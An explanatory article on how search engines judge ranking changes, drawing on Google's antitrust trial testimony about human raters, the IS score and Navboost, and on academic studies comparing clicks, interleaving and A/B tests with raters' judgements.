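# When clicks and human raters disagree about search quality

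## Two ways to judge a change to a search engine

A search engine takes a query, usually a few typed words, and returns a list of web pages ranked by software. Engineers keep changing that software, and Google makes several thousand changes to its search engine every year. Few of them help every query. A change that moves better pages to the top for one query may push a good page down for another, so a company needs evidence that a change does more good than harm before releasing it to all users.

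Search companies gather evidence about a change in two ways. They pay people, called raters, to score results against written guidelines. They also run live experiments, in which they show the change to a small share of real users and record what those users do, especially what they click. When the two kinds of evidence disagree, someone has to decide which to trust. Makers of AI chatbots have had the same problem with thumbs-up ratings from users.

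Google (2008) already described both its human evaluators and its experiments on live traffic, but much of the detail came out only when the US Justice Department and a group of states took Google to court over its dominance in search. Pandu Nayak, the Google vice president in charge of search quality, testified on October 18, 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24 (Morning Session)* (2023) records his questioning by Google's lawyer, and the same court's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) for that afternoon records his cross-examination by the government. Together, the transcripts show how a change gets from an engineer's idea to its release.

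### From an idea to a score

Google used to do badly on the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy". Nayak took this example from the launch report for DeepRank, a ranking system that uses a language model to work out what a query means. The searcher wanted to know whether one person can collect another's prescription. Google used to return a decent page about filling prescriptions, but it didn't address the "for someone" part of the query. With DeepRank, Google found a page on whether a friend or relative may pick up a patient's medicine.

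One good example proves little, so the engineer has to find out how the new code affects thousands of other queries. Google keeps standing query sets for this purpose, sampled from what its users search for. Nayak gave 15,000 queries as a typical size. Raters have already scored Google's current results for every query in the set, which gives the whole set a baseline score.

The engineer then runs the same queries through the changed software. Most changes affect only a few results. If the new code just reorders the same pages, every page keeps its old rating and the computer can calculate a new score without new ratings. If the code brings in pages that no rater has judged for that query, Google sends only those pages to raters. The engineer ends up with one score for the old ranking and one for the new. These tests need little or no approval. Nayak told the judge that Google wants its engineers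 to try things, and that this method lets them quickly see whether an idea is any good.

*Using CI Techniques For Experimentation At Scale*, by Google engineer Nilesh Jagnik, describes the system behind these tests. The system sends each query to a "base" version and a "test" version of the search engine, looks for existing ratings in an archive, and obtains any that are missing. The query sets range from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands of queries. Running 50,000 queries on both versions produces a million results, far too many for people to rate afresh for each experiment.

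In court, Nayak agreed that the score was always a human metric, but in Jagnik's system either a person or a language model following a written prompt can supply a missing rating. Jagnik considers the model's ratings more trustworthy for routinely monitoring search quality, because human ratings sometimes set off false alarms.

### Raters and their guidelines

Google had about 16,000 raters around the world when Nayak testified. They work from guidelines of about 160 pages, which they must study and take a test on before they start. Nayak called the guidelines "our product spec," meaning that they set out what Google wants its search engine to be. He said that Google publishes them online for transparency, and that they also give website owners an idea of what it considers a good page.

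Danny Sullivan, who was Google's public liaison for search, uses the query "carrot cake recipe" to explain a rater's job in *How insights from people around the world make Google Search better* (2020). The rater first checks whether a page meets the need behind the query, for example with easy instructions, helpful pictures, or a calculator for doubling the recipe. The rater then does research that hardly anyone who just wants to bake a cake would do, checking whether the author has cooking credentials, and whether other food websites have profiled the author or readers have reviewed the recipes well.

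Sullivan stresses that a rating does not directly raise or lower the page that received it. Google's index holds hundreds of billions of pages, more than people could ever keep up with. But ratings do affect the ranking indirectly. Under cross-examination, Nayak confirmed that Google sometimes uses rated results to train the models in its search engine, and that it fine-tunes one of them, RankBrain, on raters' scores. Google therefore uses raters' judgements both to help shape the ranking and to evaluate it.

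### The IS score

This process produces an IS ("information satisfaction") score from 0 to 100. The score mainly measures relevance, meaning how well the results match the query, and reliability, meaning whether they come from trustworthy sources. Raters judge single pairs of a query and a result, and Google combines their judgements into a score for each query, then into one for the whole set of queries.

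Google also tracks page quality, meaning how reliable and well made a page is, separately from whether the page matches the query. It sets yearly goals for both.

Nayak admitted that the value of one IS point was tricky to define, but said that removing all of Wikipedia from Google's index would lower the IS score by roughly half a point. By that measure, the lead of three to four points he claimed over Microsoft's search engine Bing is very large. Douglas Oard, a professor who testified for the plaintiffs, thought the lead was partly an artefact. In *Rebuttal Testimony of Professor Douglas W. Oard* (2023), he objected that Google trains its ranking on IS ratings and Bing does not, so Google had in effect been "teaching to the test". Any system that learns from a score may become better at scoring well than at serving users, and a second, independent kind of evidence is one way to detect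 this.

The version of the score in Oard's slides counts only the top five results, with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2 from first to fifth. The first result therefore counts five times as much as the fifth.

In an example with invented ratings, the pharmacy query returns five pages, and the best one, rated 90, is in third place. The engineer's change moves it to the top and pushes the first two pages down one place each.

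| Position | Weight | Old rating | Old rating × weight | New rating | New rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 90 | 29.7 | 50 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | 30 | 6 |
| Total | 2.28 | | 130.7 | | 152.5 |

Dividing each total by the sum of the weights brings it back to a scale of 0 to 100. The old order scores 130.7 / 2.28 = 57.3 and the new one 152.5 / 2.28 = 66.9, a gain of 9.6 points with the same five pages and ratings. If the engineer had only swapped the pages in fourth and fifth place, the score would have changed by about 0.2 points.

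If the score for a set of 15,000 queries is a plain average, a gain of 9.6 points on one query raises it by less than a thousandth of a point. To match Nayak's half point for Wikipedia, the change would have to help about 780 queries, or one in nineteen, by the same amount and harm none.

The arithmetic is only an illustration. The full formula is not public, so the division by 2.28 and the plain average are assumptions, and outsiders do not know how Google merges relevance and reliability into a single rating.

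The five positions include search features, such as maps and boxes with a direct answer, as well as ordinary links. When two features take the top two places, the web pages below them share only 0.78 of the total weight of 2.28, about a third. Oard pointed out that an engineer could then improve the ranking of web pages a good deal with little effect on the score. In a 2021 document that Oard quoted, Google's staff described the measure as "an approximation of user utility" and urged colleagues to look for real value to users with other metrics too.

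### Side-by-side tests and live experiments

A change with a promising IS score usually goes on to slower and more expensive tests. In a side-by-side test, a rater sees the old and new results together, says which set is better and explains why. Each comparison needs a new rating from a person, which Nayak gave as the reason Google runs far fewer of these tests. But the rater can judge the page as a whole. Five nearly identical carrot cake recipes might each earn a high rating, but a rater who sees them in one list could still prefer a more varied one.

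The second way is to test the change on real users. The standard live experiment is the A/B test, in which the company gives one group the old version and another the new one, then compares how they behave. (A lawyer at the trial used "A/B" for the side-by-side test with raters, but the term normally refers to the live test.) According to Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing*, the company usually begins by turning the change on for 0.1% of people and comparing them with a control group without it. It looks at what people click, how many queries they make, how often they abandon a query and how long they take to click on a result. Because the company chooses the people at random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the change.

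In an A/B test, each user sees only one version of the search engine, and most don't know that another exists. Users therefore don't compare the versions themselves; the test compares the averages for the two groups. Google also runs live interleaving experiments, which mix both rankings into one list. Both types of live experiment need more approval than testing a change on a set of queries.

### What each method can see

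Users have a great advantage over raters because they know what they wanted. The government's lawyer gave Nayak the example of someone who searches for how to hang a 500-pound picture. A person who has done such a job before can use that knowledge to judge the results, while a rater may have no idea which ones are useful. Nayak replied that raters try to take the view of a typical user, who has probably never hung a 500-pound picture either. But he accepted the general point, saying that every user comes with an intent "which you can only hope to guess".

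Live experiments also cover things that no query set contains. In 2008 Google received many millions of queries a day that it had never seen before, and a sample of past queries cannot include those. A live test also shows whether people notice a new feature and whether the page loads more slowly.

Raters look up the author of a health page, compare the page with 160 pages of criteria and mark it down if the source is poor, even if it has the kind of headline users click on. Nayak gave clickbait as the reason Google does not simply follow its live experiments, which he called useful but at times "extremely misleading", particularly about page quality. The effect on actual launches was large and is covered separately.

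Engineers can also learn more easily from a rater's verdict than from clicks. If the score drops, the engineer can open the queries that lost points and see which page a rater disliked. With clicks, the engineer can't tell whether a user who clicked the third result and left had found the answer or given up. *Ranking for Research*, an internal presentation for Google's researchers, describes the link between user behaviour and result quality as "tenuous". Google needs a lot of traffic to draw any conclusion from behaviour, and single cases are hard to interpret.

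Some aspects of search quality are hard to measure with either raters or clicks. The same presentation lists eighteen aspects, including freshness, topical diversity, privacy and the health of the web as a whole. A rater looking at one query and one page would struggle to judge the health of the web, and a user's click provides almost no evidence about it.

### Launch review

The evidence finally goes to the people who decide whether to release a change to everyone. At the time of Google's *Video! The search quality meeting, uncut (annotated)* (2012), they met every Thursday for a "Quality Launch Review", which offices from Zurich to Tokyo joined by video. Google filmed one of these meetings in December 2011. The change discussed improved spelling suggestions for queries of more than ten words and affected only 0.1% of traffic. Like every change, it still had its own search quality analyst,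 who was not on the team that built it and gave a separate opinion on whether it was good for users. Analysts' reports included results from both clicks and side-by-side tests, and sometimes ran to more than 25 pages.

At a 2018 meeting that CNBC attended, a team presented its data to Nayak and to Ben Gomes, then a senior figure in Google's search division. The presentation and discussion took only about 20 minutes, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Seems Not Much Has Changes At Google's Internal Search Quality Meetings* (2018). Google does not launch changes that perform poorly. The team may rework or drop them, according to Search Engine Land's *An Unprecedented Video Glimpse Into How Google Crafts Its Search Results*.

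Nayak said that besides quality, reviewers weigh how much computing capacity a change uses, how complex it is and how much it slows the search engine down. In earlier years, somebody had the job of reporting the delay each launch would cause but could not really stop a launch, and delays gradually increased. Google has since given its teams fixed budgets for delay.

A change can even pass because it has no meaningful effect on search quality. In 2017 a team at Google proposed cutting the user data behind Navboost, a ranking signal built from past clicks, from 18 months to 13. Less data is quicker to process, so the team hoped to find no meaningful change in quality. They found none in an evaluation on random traffic, a side-by-side test with raters or a live experiment, and the reviewers approved the proposal.

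The latest yearly counts Google publishes are for 2023. Comparing them with the figures Sullivan gave for 2019 shows which kinds of testing have grown.

| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Search quality tests with raters | 383,605 | 719,326 |
| Side-by-side tests | 62,937 | 124,942 |
| Live experiments | over 17,000 | 16,871 |
| Launches | about 3,600 | 4,781 |

Both kinds of rater test roughly doubled, while the number of live experiments hardly changed. Google's figures for 2022, which Resoneo's *Google leak* repeats, were 894,660 quality tests, 148,038 side-by-sides and 13,280 live experiments. Despite their overall rise, rater tests fell the following year, while live experiments increased.

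The 43 to 1 ratio in the table doesn't measure a preference for raters over clicks, because rerunning a query set is much easier than running a live experiment. The judge asked Nayak what was being counted on a slide that gave a total of 616,386, for which the testimony gives no year. Nayak answered that each was a single experiment, and that there were so many because they were easy to run. An engineer who adjusts a setting ten times and reruns the query set each time may add ten to the total without any rater doing new work. A live experiment requires approval, working software and many users.

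The counts also don't show what happens when a change does better with raters but worse with users. Nayak described IS as Google's most important measure of search quality, and Oard told the same court that user data was "key to launch decisions". Google has not published a rule for how large a gain on one measure must be to outweigh a loss on the other.

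## How often clicks and judges pick the same winner

Researchers at universities and search companies have tested whether clicks favour the same results as human raters, whom their papers call judges. Bing's judges were trained raters like Google's, while a study at Cornell University used judges who had detailed instructions but no special training. In these studies, simple click measures were a poor guide to quality. Comparing what a user clicked with what the same user could have clicked instead worked much better.

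### Where people look before they click

In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) used an eye tracker to record which Google results people read before they clicked. In the first phase, 34 Cornell undergraduates searched Google to answer the same ten questions, writing their own queries. For five questions, the students had to find a particular page, such as the route map for Greyhound buses. For the other five, they had to find a fact, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. The eye tracker produced usable recordings for 29 of the students.

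For the second phase, the researchers recruited 22 more students, 16 of whom gave usable recordings. Software between the browser and Google kept the results in their normal order for one group, swapped the top two for another, and reversed the whole page, usually ten results, for the rest. When the researchers asked afterwards, none of the students had suspected anything.

Five judges then ranked the results on each page by how promising their abstracts looked. An abstract is what the page shows for each result, mainly a title, a short extract and the address. In the first phase, when two judges both had a preference between two abstracts, they chose the same one 89.5% of the time. That is about the most agreement that could be expected between clicks and the judges.

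The students looked at the first two abstracts almost equally often, but clicked the first far more often. Google may have put the better result first, or people may favour whatever is at the top. The judges' orderings let the researchers separate these explanations. The table counts the searches in the second phase in which a student clicked only one of the top two results.

| Order shown | Abstract the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
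|---|---|---|---|
| Google's | First | 19 | 1 |
| Google's | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

Across both groups, students chose the better abstract in 34 of 36 cases when it came first, but in only 9 of 24 when it came second. This is position bias, the tendency of a result to get more clicks just because it is higher on the page.

Joachims and colleagues suspected that the students trusted Google to put the best result first. Some students may also have taken the first result that seemed good enough, without comparing it with anything. In the first phase, the eye tracker recorded a look at the second abstract before only 57% of clicks on the first. Both habits inflate the click count of the top result.

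Students showed another bias on the reversed pages, where they clicked on abstracts that the judges liked less. The researchers numbered the abstracts on each page, starting with 1 for the judges' favourite, and the average number of a clicked abstract rose from 2.10 on normal pages to 2.45 on reversed ones. This happened even though students reacted to the bad order by clicking further down the page, at an average position of 4.03 instead of 2.66. A click on a poor page of results is therefore weaker evidence of quality than a click on a good one.

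### Preferences instead of counts

Because of these biases, a click isn't reliable evidence that a result is good, but it can still show that the user preferred one result to another. Suppose a user clicks the first, third and fifth results. People mostly read from the top down, so the user probably saw the second result and skipped it in favour of the third. By the same reasoning, the user preferred the fifth result to both the second and the fourth. The click on the first result doesn't show a preference, because the user skipped nothing to get there.

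In the first phase, preferences that the researchers inferred in this way matched the judges' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 83.0% for the group with reversed pages, so the method still worked when the ranking was very bad. Position bias leads people to click near the top of the page, and this rule uses a click only when somebody has passed over a higher result.

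Other rules were less robust. One assumed that a clicked result was better than the unclicked result directly below it. It matched the judges 84.1% of the time in the first phase, but it mostly confirmed Google's existing order. It would have been 62.4% accurate even if users had blindly clicked the top result every time. On reversed pages, where Google's order no longer helped, its accuracy was 70.0%.

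The study was small, and the students in it were given specific tasks. Someone who has to find the date of a primary election has little reason to click on a sensational headline, so 80.8% may be too high an estimate for ordinary browsing.

### Rankings made worse on purpose

The Cornell study tested whether clicks could put individual results in the right order, but a launch decision depends on which of two whole rankings is better. Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims studied that question in *How Does Clickthrough Data Reflect Retrieval Quality?* (2008). They experimented on the search engine of arXiv.org, a free online archive of scientific papers, and deliberately made some of its rankings worse, so they knew which ranking should win before anyone clicked.

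*Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics* (Radlinski and Craswell, 2010) reports that several common measures did not reliably follow the quality of the ranking, although the differences in quality were large. These measures were the time to the first click, the position of the clicked results and the share of searches without a click. Interleaving, which mixes two rankings into one list, identified the better ranking quickly and reliably.

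Measures like the time to the first click are hard to interpret because people differ so much. A careful reader takes longer to click than someone in a hurry, whatever the quality of the results. If one group sees the good ranking and another sees the bad one, these personal differences can easily hide the difference between the rankings. A worse ranking can also move the measure in either direction. When a good result drops from first place to fourth, one user may search longer for it, while another settles for the new top result and clicks as quickly as before.

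With interleaving, each user chooses between results from both rankings, so a slow reader affects both equally. The experiment on arXiv.org showed that interleaving could detect when a ranking had been deliberately made worse. But nobody had judged the arXiv.org papers for relevance, so the experiment left open whether interleaving would agree with raters about the changes that engineers actually propose.

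### Team-draft interleaving

The 2008 study introduced a form of interleaving that has since become the most common. It works like two captains picking teams for a friendly match. For each search, the software does the following:

1. It tosses a coin to decide which ranking goes first.
2. It takes the highest result from that ranking that is not yet in the mixed list, adds it to the list and records which ranking supplied it.
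3. It does the same with the other ranking.
4. It tosses the coin again and repeats the process until the list is long enough.
5. It shows the list to the user and credits each clicked result to the ranking that supplied it.

For example, suppose the old ranking for a query is P, Q, R, S and the new one is R, P, T, Q. In the first round, the new ranking wins the coin toss, so its top result, R, goes first in the mixed list. The old ranking then supplies P. In the second round, the old ranking wins the toss and supplies Q, its highest remaining result. The new ranking then supplies T, because R and P are already in the list. The user sees R, P, Q, T and clicks three of them.

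| Place in mixed list | Result | Place in old ranking | Place in new ranking | Supplied by | Clicked? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 3 | 1 | New | Yes | New |
| 2 | P | 1 | 2 | Old | No | None |
| 3 | Q | 2 | 4 | Old | Yes | Old |
| 4 | T | Not in top 4 | 3 | New | Yes | New |

The new ranking gets two credits and the old one gets one, so the new ranking wins this search. In the version that Radlinski and Craswell used, a win counts as one vote whatever the margin. The order of the clicks doesn't matter, and neither do repeat clicks on the same result. If the rankings tie, the search counts for neither.

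Three of the four results here appear in both rankings, and each was credited to the ranking that placed it higher. A click on R is therefore evidence for the new ranking, which moved R from third place to first.

Position bias still affects the clicks, but the coin tosses keep it from favouring either ranking over many searches. In this example they could have produced four lists, with R and P in the top two places in either order and Q and T below them in either order. A user who always clicks the top result would vote for the new ranking in two of the lists and for the old ranking in the other two.

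When both rankings start with the same result, the coin toss alone determines which ranking gets credit for a click on it. This happens very often with queries for a particular website. In one experiment on Bing, 96% of the searches for "facebook" that led to a click had a click on the top result, which was the same in both rankings. These random credits cancel out on average, but they add noise. Researchers can remove this noise by giving no credit for clicks on the results that both rankings start with.

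### Five comparisons on Bing

Radlinski and Craswell, both at Microsoft, compared interleaving with raters' scores for five pairs of Bing rankings from the search engine's normal development. Three pairs compared major versions A, B and C with each other. The other two tested small changes. Change D altered how Bing handled rare queries and had a large effect on a few searches, while change E adjusted some settings and had a small effect on many.

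For the raters' side, the researchers used about 12,000 real queries. Trained judges had graded the top ten results from each ranking on a five-point scale from "bad" to "perfect". The researchers turned the grades into scores in three ways, and the one that came closest to the clicks was NDCG, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain. For one query, the score over the top five results is

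NDCG = (1/N) × the sum, over positions j = 1 to 5, of (2^rel(j) − 1) / log(j + 1)

Here rel(j) is the grade of the result in position j, and N is the highest sum possible with the known results for that query, so a perfect order scores 1. The researchers averaged the scores over all queries and expressed the differences in points out of 100.

The logarithm gives lower positions less weight. If the first result has a weight of 1, the next four have weights of about 0.63, 0.5, 0.43 and 0.39. The first result counts about two and a half times as much as the fifth, compared with five times in the version of Google's IS score that Oard presented. The power of two makes high grades count for much more than middling ones. If the grades run from 0 to 4, a result graded 4 contributes 15 and a result graded 3 contributes only 7.

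To measure users' preferences, the researchers ran each interleaving experiment until it had about 220,000 searches with at least one click (190,000 for A against C, because of a configuration error). The table shows each method's measure of the lead held by the ranking that Bing's developers expected to win.

| Comparison | Lead in NDCG, in points | Share of searches won with interleaving |
|---|---|---|
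| A and C | 1.41 | 51.4% |
| B and C | 0.83 | 51.2% |
| A and B | 0.58 | 50.9% |
| Change D | 0.20 | 50.6% |
| Change E | 0.01 | 49.6% |

Judges and clicks picked the same winner in four of the five comparisons, and both ranked the five differences in the same order of size. The correlation between the two columns was 0.88, which is barely statistically significant with only five comparisons (p = 0.048). The comparisons were also not fully independent. The NDCG gap between A and C is the sum of the other two major gaps, 0.58 and 0.83, so the third major comparison adds no new information from the judges.

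The margins are small, but they come from a very large number of searches. If each of 220,000 searches produced a winner, chance alone would move the share more than about 0.2 percentage points from 50% only one time in twenty. The 49.6% for change E therefore shows a small but real preference for the version the developers had expected to lose.

The judges' verdict on change E was less clear. The two versions had nearly equal NDCG scores, and even a sample of 10,000 queries could not settle which was better. The new version scored higher on two simpler measures, which divide results into relevant and irrelevant, whereas users' clicks showed a small but clear preference for the old version. On one of these measures, mean average precision, the new version led in about 85% of random samples of 10,000 queries, but the lead was never statistically significant.

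One possible cause is the age of the queries. Radlinski and Craswell noted that the judged queries were sampled a few years before the live experiments, and that people's searches had changed since then. They suggested this to explain a different puzzle in their data, but it could matter for change E as well. A small adjustment may help one year's queries and slightly harm another's, in which case the judges and the users could both be right about the searches they saw.

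For change D, the same judges' ratings gave opposite results depending on the formula. By NDCG, the change improved Bing, in agreement with the clicks. By precision, the share of relevant results in the top five, it made Bing worse. The researchers attributed this to relevant results dropping out of the top five for common queries more often than they entered it for rare queries. When they also counted the middle grade as relevant, the simpler measures came closer to NDCG. A company that prefers raters to clicks still has to choose how to combine the ratings, and for a small change this choice can determine which version wins.

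### How much evidence each method needs

The researchers also tested how much data each method needed to find its winner. They drew 1,000 random samples of queries or searches at each of several sizes and checked which ranking won in each sample.

Interleaving found the same winner about 95% of the time with 50,000 clicked searches. To be equally reliable, the judges needed about 5,000 queries for the major comparisons and more than 10,000 for the small changes. Grading the top ten results of two rankings for 5,000 queries takes between 50,000 and 100,000 ratings, depending on how many results the rankings share. A popular search engine collects 50,000 clicked searches quickly, without paying anyone for them.

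At the time, academic tests of search engines typically used only 50 to 200 judged queries. In samples of that size, the better Bing ranking won between 50% and 90% of the time, depending on the comparison. Small samples could mislead for change D, which, by mean average precision, slightly harmed many common queries and greatly helped some rare ones. A small sample often contained no rare queries, so the old version usually won, but the new version won in large samples.

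A change also affected more searches when measured by judges' ratings than by clicks. Between versions A and C, NDCG changed for 82% of queries, but only 40% of clicked searches included a click below the results that both versions shared at the top. Someone who searches for "usps" and clicks the first link does not care whether the fourth changed. Raters' scores include every change in the top five results, while interleaving counts only those that affect a result somebody clicks.

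An engineer can sometimes trace an interleaving result to a single page. In 27 searches for "shaun cassidy ruby and the rockits", a query about a singer and his television series, users' clicks gave one of the versions a win. In 19 of these searches, the deciding click was on the Wikipedia page about Cassidy, which version C placed higher, and C won all 19. An engineer can learn much more from this than from a fall in the total number of clicks. But it works only for queries that come up often enough, because rare queries produce too few clicks to study.

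The researchers then weighted clicks by their position on the page. Giving more weight to clicks further down raised the rate at which samples of 1,000 searches identified the right winner from 70.2% to 72.2%, while giving more weight to clicks near the top lowered it to 66.5%. This fits the eye-tracking results, because a user who passes over the top results usually chooses more deliberately than one who takes the first link.

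### Interleaving and A/B tests

Interleaving can also disagree with A/B tests, which need far more data. *Large-scale validation and analysis of interleaved search evaluation* (Chapelle and colleagues, 2012) compared the methods using data from Yahoo, Bing and arXiv.org. It paired five A/B tests with interleaving experiments and found that the A/B tests needed 145 times as much data to reach statistical significance, according to *Predicting Search Satisfaction Metrics with Interleaved Comparisons* (Schuth, Hofmann and Radlinski, 2015). Among the A/B measures, the share of searches with a click on the top result picked the known winner most reliably.

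Schuth and colleagues then did a larger comparison, using 38 changes to a commercial search engine that had gone through both an A/B test and an interleaving experiment in the first nine months of 2014. The tests covered users in the United States and recorded more than three billion clicks.

The researchers calculated how many queries each method needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. On average, A/B tests needed between 10 million and 100 million, and interleaving needed between 100,000 and a million. The strength of the evidence in such a test grows with √n × μ/σ, where n is the number of searches, μ is the average difference between the rankings and σ is the random variation from one search to the next. Because of the square root, a test that needs only a hundredth of the data must have a μ/σ about ten times as high. Interleaving has a higher ratio because it compares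 both rankings on the same user.

A search engine that gets a billion queries a day and tests a change on 0.1% of them would collect a million test queries a day. Interleaving would have enough queries within a day, while an A/B test would take between ten days and more than three months.

To check whether interleaving's faster answer was also the right one, the researchers compared the winner of each interleaving experiment with the winner of the A/B test on eight measures. Four count searches with a certain kind of click, and four measure the time until such a click. Half of the measures include only "satisfied" clicks, a more refined version of long clicks. A model used the time spent on the page, how hard the page was to read, and the topics of the page and the query to estimate whether the user was satisfied. It was right for 77% of the clicks that people had labelled.

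The first two numeric columns in the table show how often interleaving picked the same winner as the full A/B test. The last two give estimates of how often another A/B test would pick that winner, one for a test with only as many queries as the interleaving experiment and the other for a full-size test.

| A/B measure | Interleaving, all clicks | Interleaving, satisfied clicks only | Small A/B test | Full-size A/B test |
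|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any click | 63% | 84% | 63% | 94% |
| Click on top result | 71% | 76% | 62% | 95% |
| Satisfied click | 71% | 87% | 61% | 96% |
| Satisfied click on top result | 76% | 82% | 60% | 95% |
| Time to first click | 53% | 47% | 58% | 91% |
| Time to click on top result | 45% | 45% | 59% | 90% |
| Time to satisfied click | 47% | 53% | 59% | 88% |
| Time to satisfied click on top result | 42% | 53% | 60% | 87% |

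Ordinary interleaving agreed with the human raters on 16 to 29 of the 38 changes, depending on which of eight measures was used. With only 38 changes, agreement has to exceed 68% to differ significantly from chance, and it did so for three of the measures.

Interleaving agreed with the A/B measure of satisfied clicks much more often when it gave credit only for satisfied clicks, picking the same winner for 33 of the 38 changes (87%). An A/B test with the same amount of data would have matched the full test only 61% of the time, so interleaving was better at predicting the result of a long A/B test from a short experiment.

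The 87% may be slightly too high, since it was the best result from 64 combinations that the researchers tried. But when they tuned the method on some of the changes and tested it on others, agreement for satisfied clicks was still 84% to 85%. For the measure that counts any click, the best setting discarded 58% of all clicks and raised agreement from 63% to 82%.

Interleaving hardly ever predicted the time-based A/B measures better than chance, even with satisfied clicks. Schuth and colleagues judged interleaving by its agreement with the A/B measures, so by their standard it failed here. But on arXiv.org, the time to the first click had failed to track even large, deliberate reductions in quality, so disagreement with such a measure is weak evidence against interleaving. Tuning interleaving to take time into account raised agreement on the time measures to between 50% and 68%. This made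 interleaving better at predicting those measures, but not necessarily at finding the ranking that served users best.

None of these A/B measures came from asking users whether they had found what they needed. Even the measure of satisfied clicks relied on a model's estimate of whether users were satisfied. A/B tests and interleaving may agree partly because both depend on clicks, and they can share the same errors. Agreement between interleaving and raters is stronger evidence because the two have less in common.

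### What interleaving misses

Interleaving compares two rankings on the same page, so it can't test changes that affect both equally, such as a faster results page or a new layout. Mixing the rankings also breaks up any list that engineers designed as a unit, such as a varied set of recipes, while an A/B test keeps it whole.

Interleaving also measures only which of two rankings is better, so one of them wins even if both are bad. And because every user sees a mixture of the two, the experiment cannot show whether people would search more or less often after using the new ranking for a month.

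Interleaving gives neither ranking credit for a search without a click. Some of these users gave up, while others read the answer on the results page and left satisfied.

A more serious weakness is that users choose from abstracts before they have seen the pages. Joachims and colleagues had judges assess the abstracts and pages from the second phase. Preferences inferred from skipped results matched the judges' preferences 83.1% of the time for abstracts and 78.2% for pages. The gap is modest, but Google's results in that study were mostly honest attempts to answer the question. It could be much wider where website owners write titles to attract clicks.

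Schuth and colleagues cite earlier findings that highlighted words in a title, and the length of the title and extract, can bias interleaving. Correcting for these effects brought interleaving results closer to those of raters. Without the correction, a ranking that favours pages with eye-catching titles could win even if its pages were no better.

Counting only satisfied clicks removes part of the problem, because a ranking gets no credit when a user falls for a misleading title and comes straight back. But the method depends on users noticing that a page is poor. Someone who believes false medical advice and spends five minutes reading it looks the same in the click data as someone who found a reliable answer. A rater who checks the author's credentials might be able to tell the two pages apart. Google met the difficulty of relying on users to notice poor pages when it tried to reduce clickbait.

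## Navboost and the use of clicks in Google's ranking

Google uses clicks to rank results as well as to test changes. Its best-known system for this is Navboost, which dates from about 2005 and moves pages up or down according to what earlier users clicked. A click can therefore affect the results other people get for the same query months later.

For years Google avoided confirming that it used clicks to rank pages, because website owners might try to manipulate the data. It did say publicly that it used clicks to evaluate its search engine. Eric Lehman, who worked on Google's search ranking for more than 17 years, explained this policy in his testimony at the antitrust trial (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Public Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 7*, 2023). Some employees saw no point in the secrecy since, as Lehman put it, "pretty much everybody knows".

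### What Navboost stores

Navboost works like a very large table. Each entry holds a query, a page and the number of times people who typed that query clicked on that page. Nayak described it this way in a call with Google's lawyers and an expert witness, and notes of the call became a government exhibit, the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). Google can use the table to look up the pages people clicked for a query or the queries that led people to a page. The counts cover the most recent 13 months.

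Google also splits the table by place and device, because the same query can mean different things in different places or on different devices. Under cross-examination in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Nayak discussed an example from a 2014 issue of his weekly newsletter on search quality. People who typed "Norton Pub" on a desktop meant the Norton publishing company, while people on phones wanted a pub called Norton. With a single table, each group's clicks would have distorted the other's results.

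Google needs separate click counts for different places as well as different devices. Even among phone users alone, the first and third most clicked results were about a pub in Rochester, New York, which was no use to somebody in California.

Nayak played down the harm of showing users results ranked for the wrong device. Phone users who search for Bank of America often want the nearest cash machine, and desktop users want online banking. A phone user who gets the desktop order only has to scroll down a little to reach the map.

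### Where Navboost and Glue act

A query can match as many as ten million pages, too many for Google to examine closely. It narrows them down in stages:

1. Google looks up the query's words in its index, which lists the pages that contain each word. The likeliest good pages come early in each list, so Google can stop once it has tens of thousands of matches.
2. It scores these pages with many signals and keeps a few hundred. Navboost is one of the signals. Others use the words on the page, the links to it and the user's location.
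3. It adjusts the scores of the remaining pages with deep learning systems. These need more computing power, and one of them, RankBrain, handles only the top 20 or 30 pages.

The government's lawyer suggested several times that Navboost was the main factor in the second stage. Nayak disagreed, because many pages have no clicks and Google needs other signals to judge them. Navboost also can't help a page that Google did not find in the first stage.

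Glue extends Navboost to everything else on the results page, such as maps, images and boxes with a direct answer. Judge Amit Mehta described Glue's data in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). For each search, Google logs the query, the user's location and device, what appeared on the page, and what the user did there, including clicks, how long the mouse hovered over something and how long the user stayed.

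People use a map differently from a link, so counting clicks would be a poor way to compare them. Edward Fox, a professor who testified for Google, explained in a report that Oard quotes that Glue combines clicks, hovers, scrolls and swipes into a common measure. Google uses Glue to help decide whether a feature appears and how high on the page. Glue comes in later than Navboost, as one of the signals for Tangram, which arranges the page.

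### Long and short clicks

A click alone doesn't show whether the page was any good, so Google also looks at how long people stay. After a short click, the user comes back to Google fairly soon, while after a long click they might come back after two minutes. According to Lehman, the definitions of short and long clicks varied a lot over the years.

The US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) contains notes on a call that included Google's lawyers and Hyung-Jin Kim, a Google engineer who spent many years developing Navboost. Kim named three fundamental signals: the links to a page, the words on it, and clicks. He said the click signal was historically how long a user stayed on a page before going back to the results. Google combines the three into a score for the page's relevance to the query.

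The number of seconds that makes a click long is not public. Google documents leaked in 2024 named some components of the ranking system, but Kim said the documents did not describe the curves and thresholds that turn a measurement into a score.

Lehman called click length "a pretty noisy signal" and said it correlated only weakly with relevance. Someone who needs a phone number may find it at once and return to Google satisfied. Someone else may spend five minutes on a video, partly because the presenter keeps asking people to subscribe. Other users open three results in separate tabs, or don't return to Google that day.

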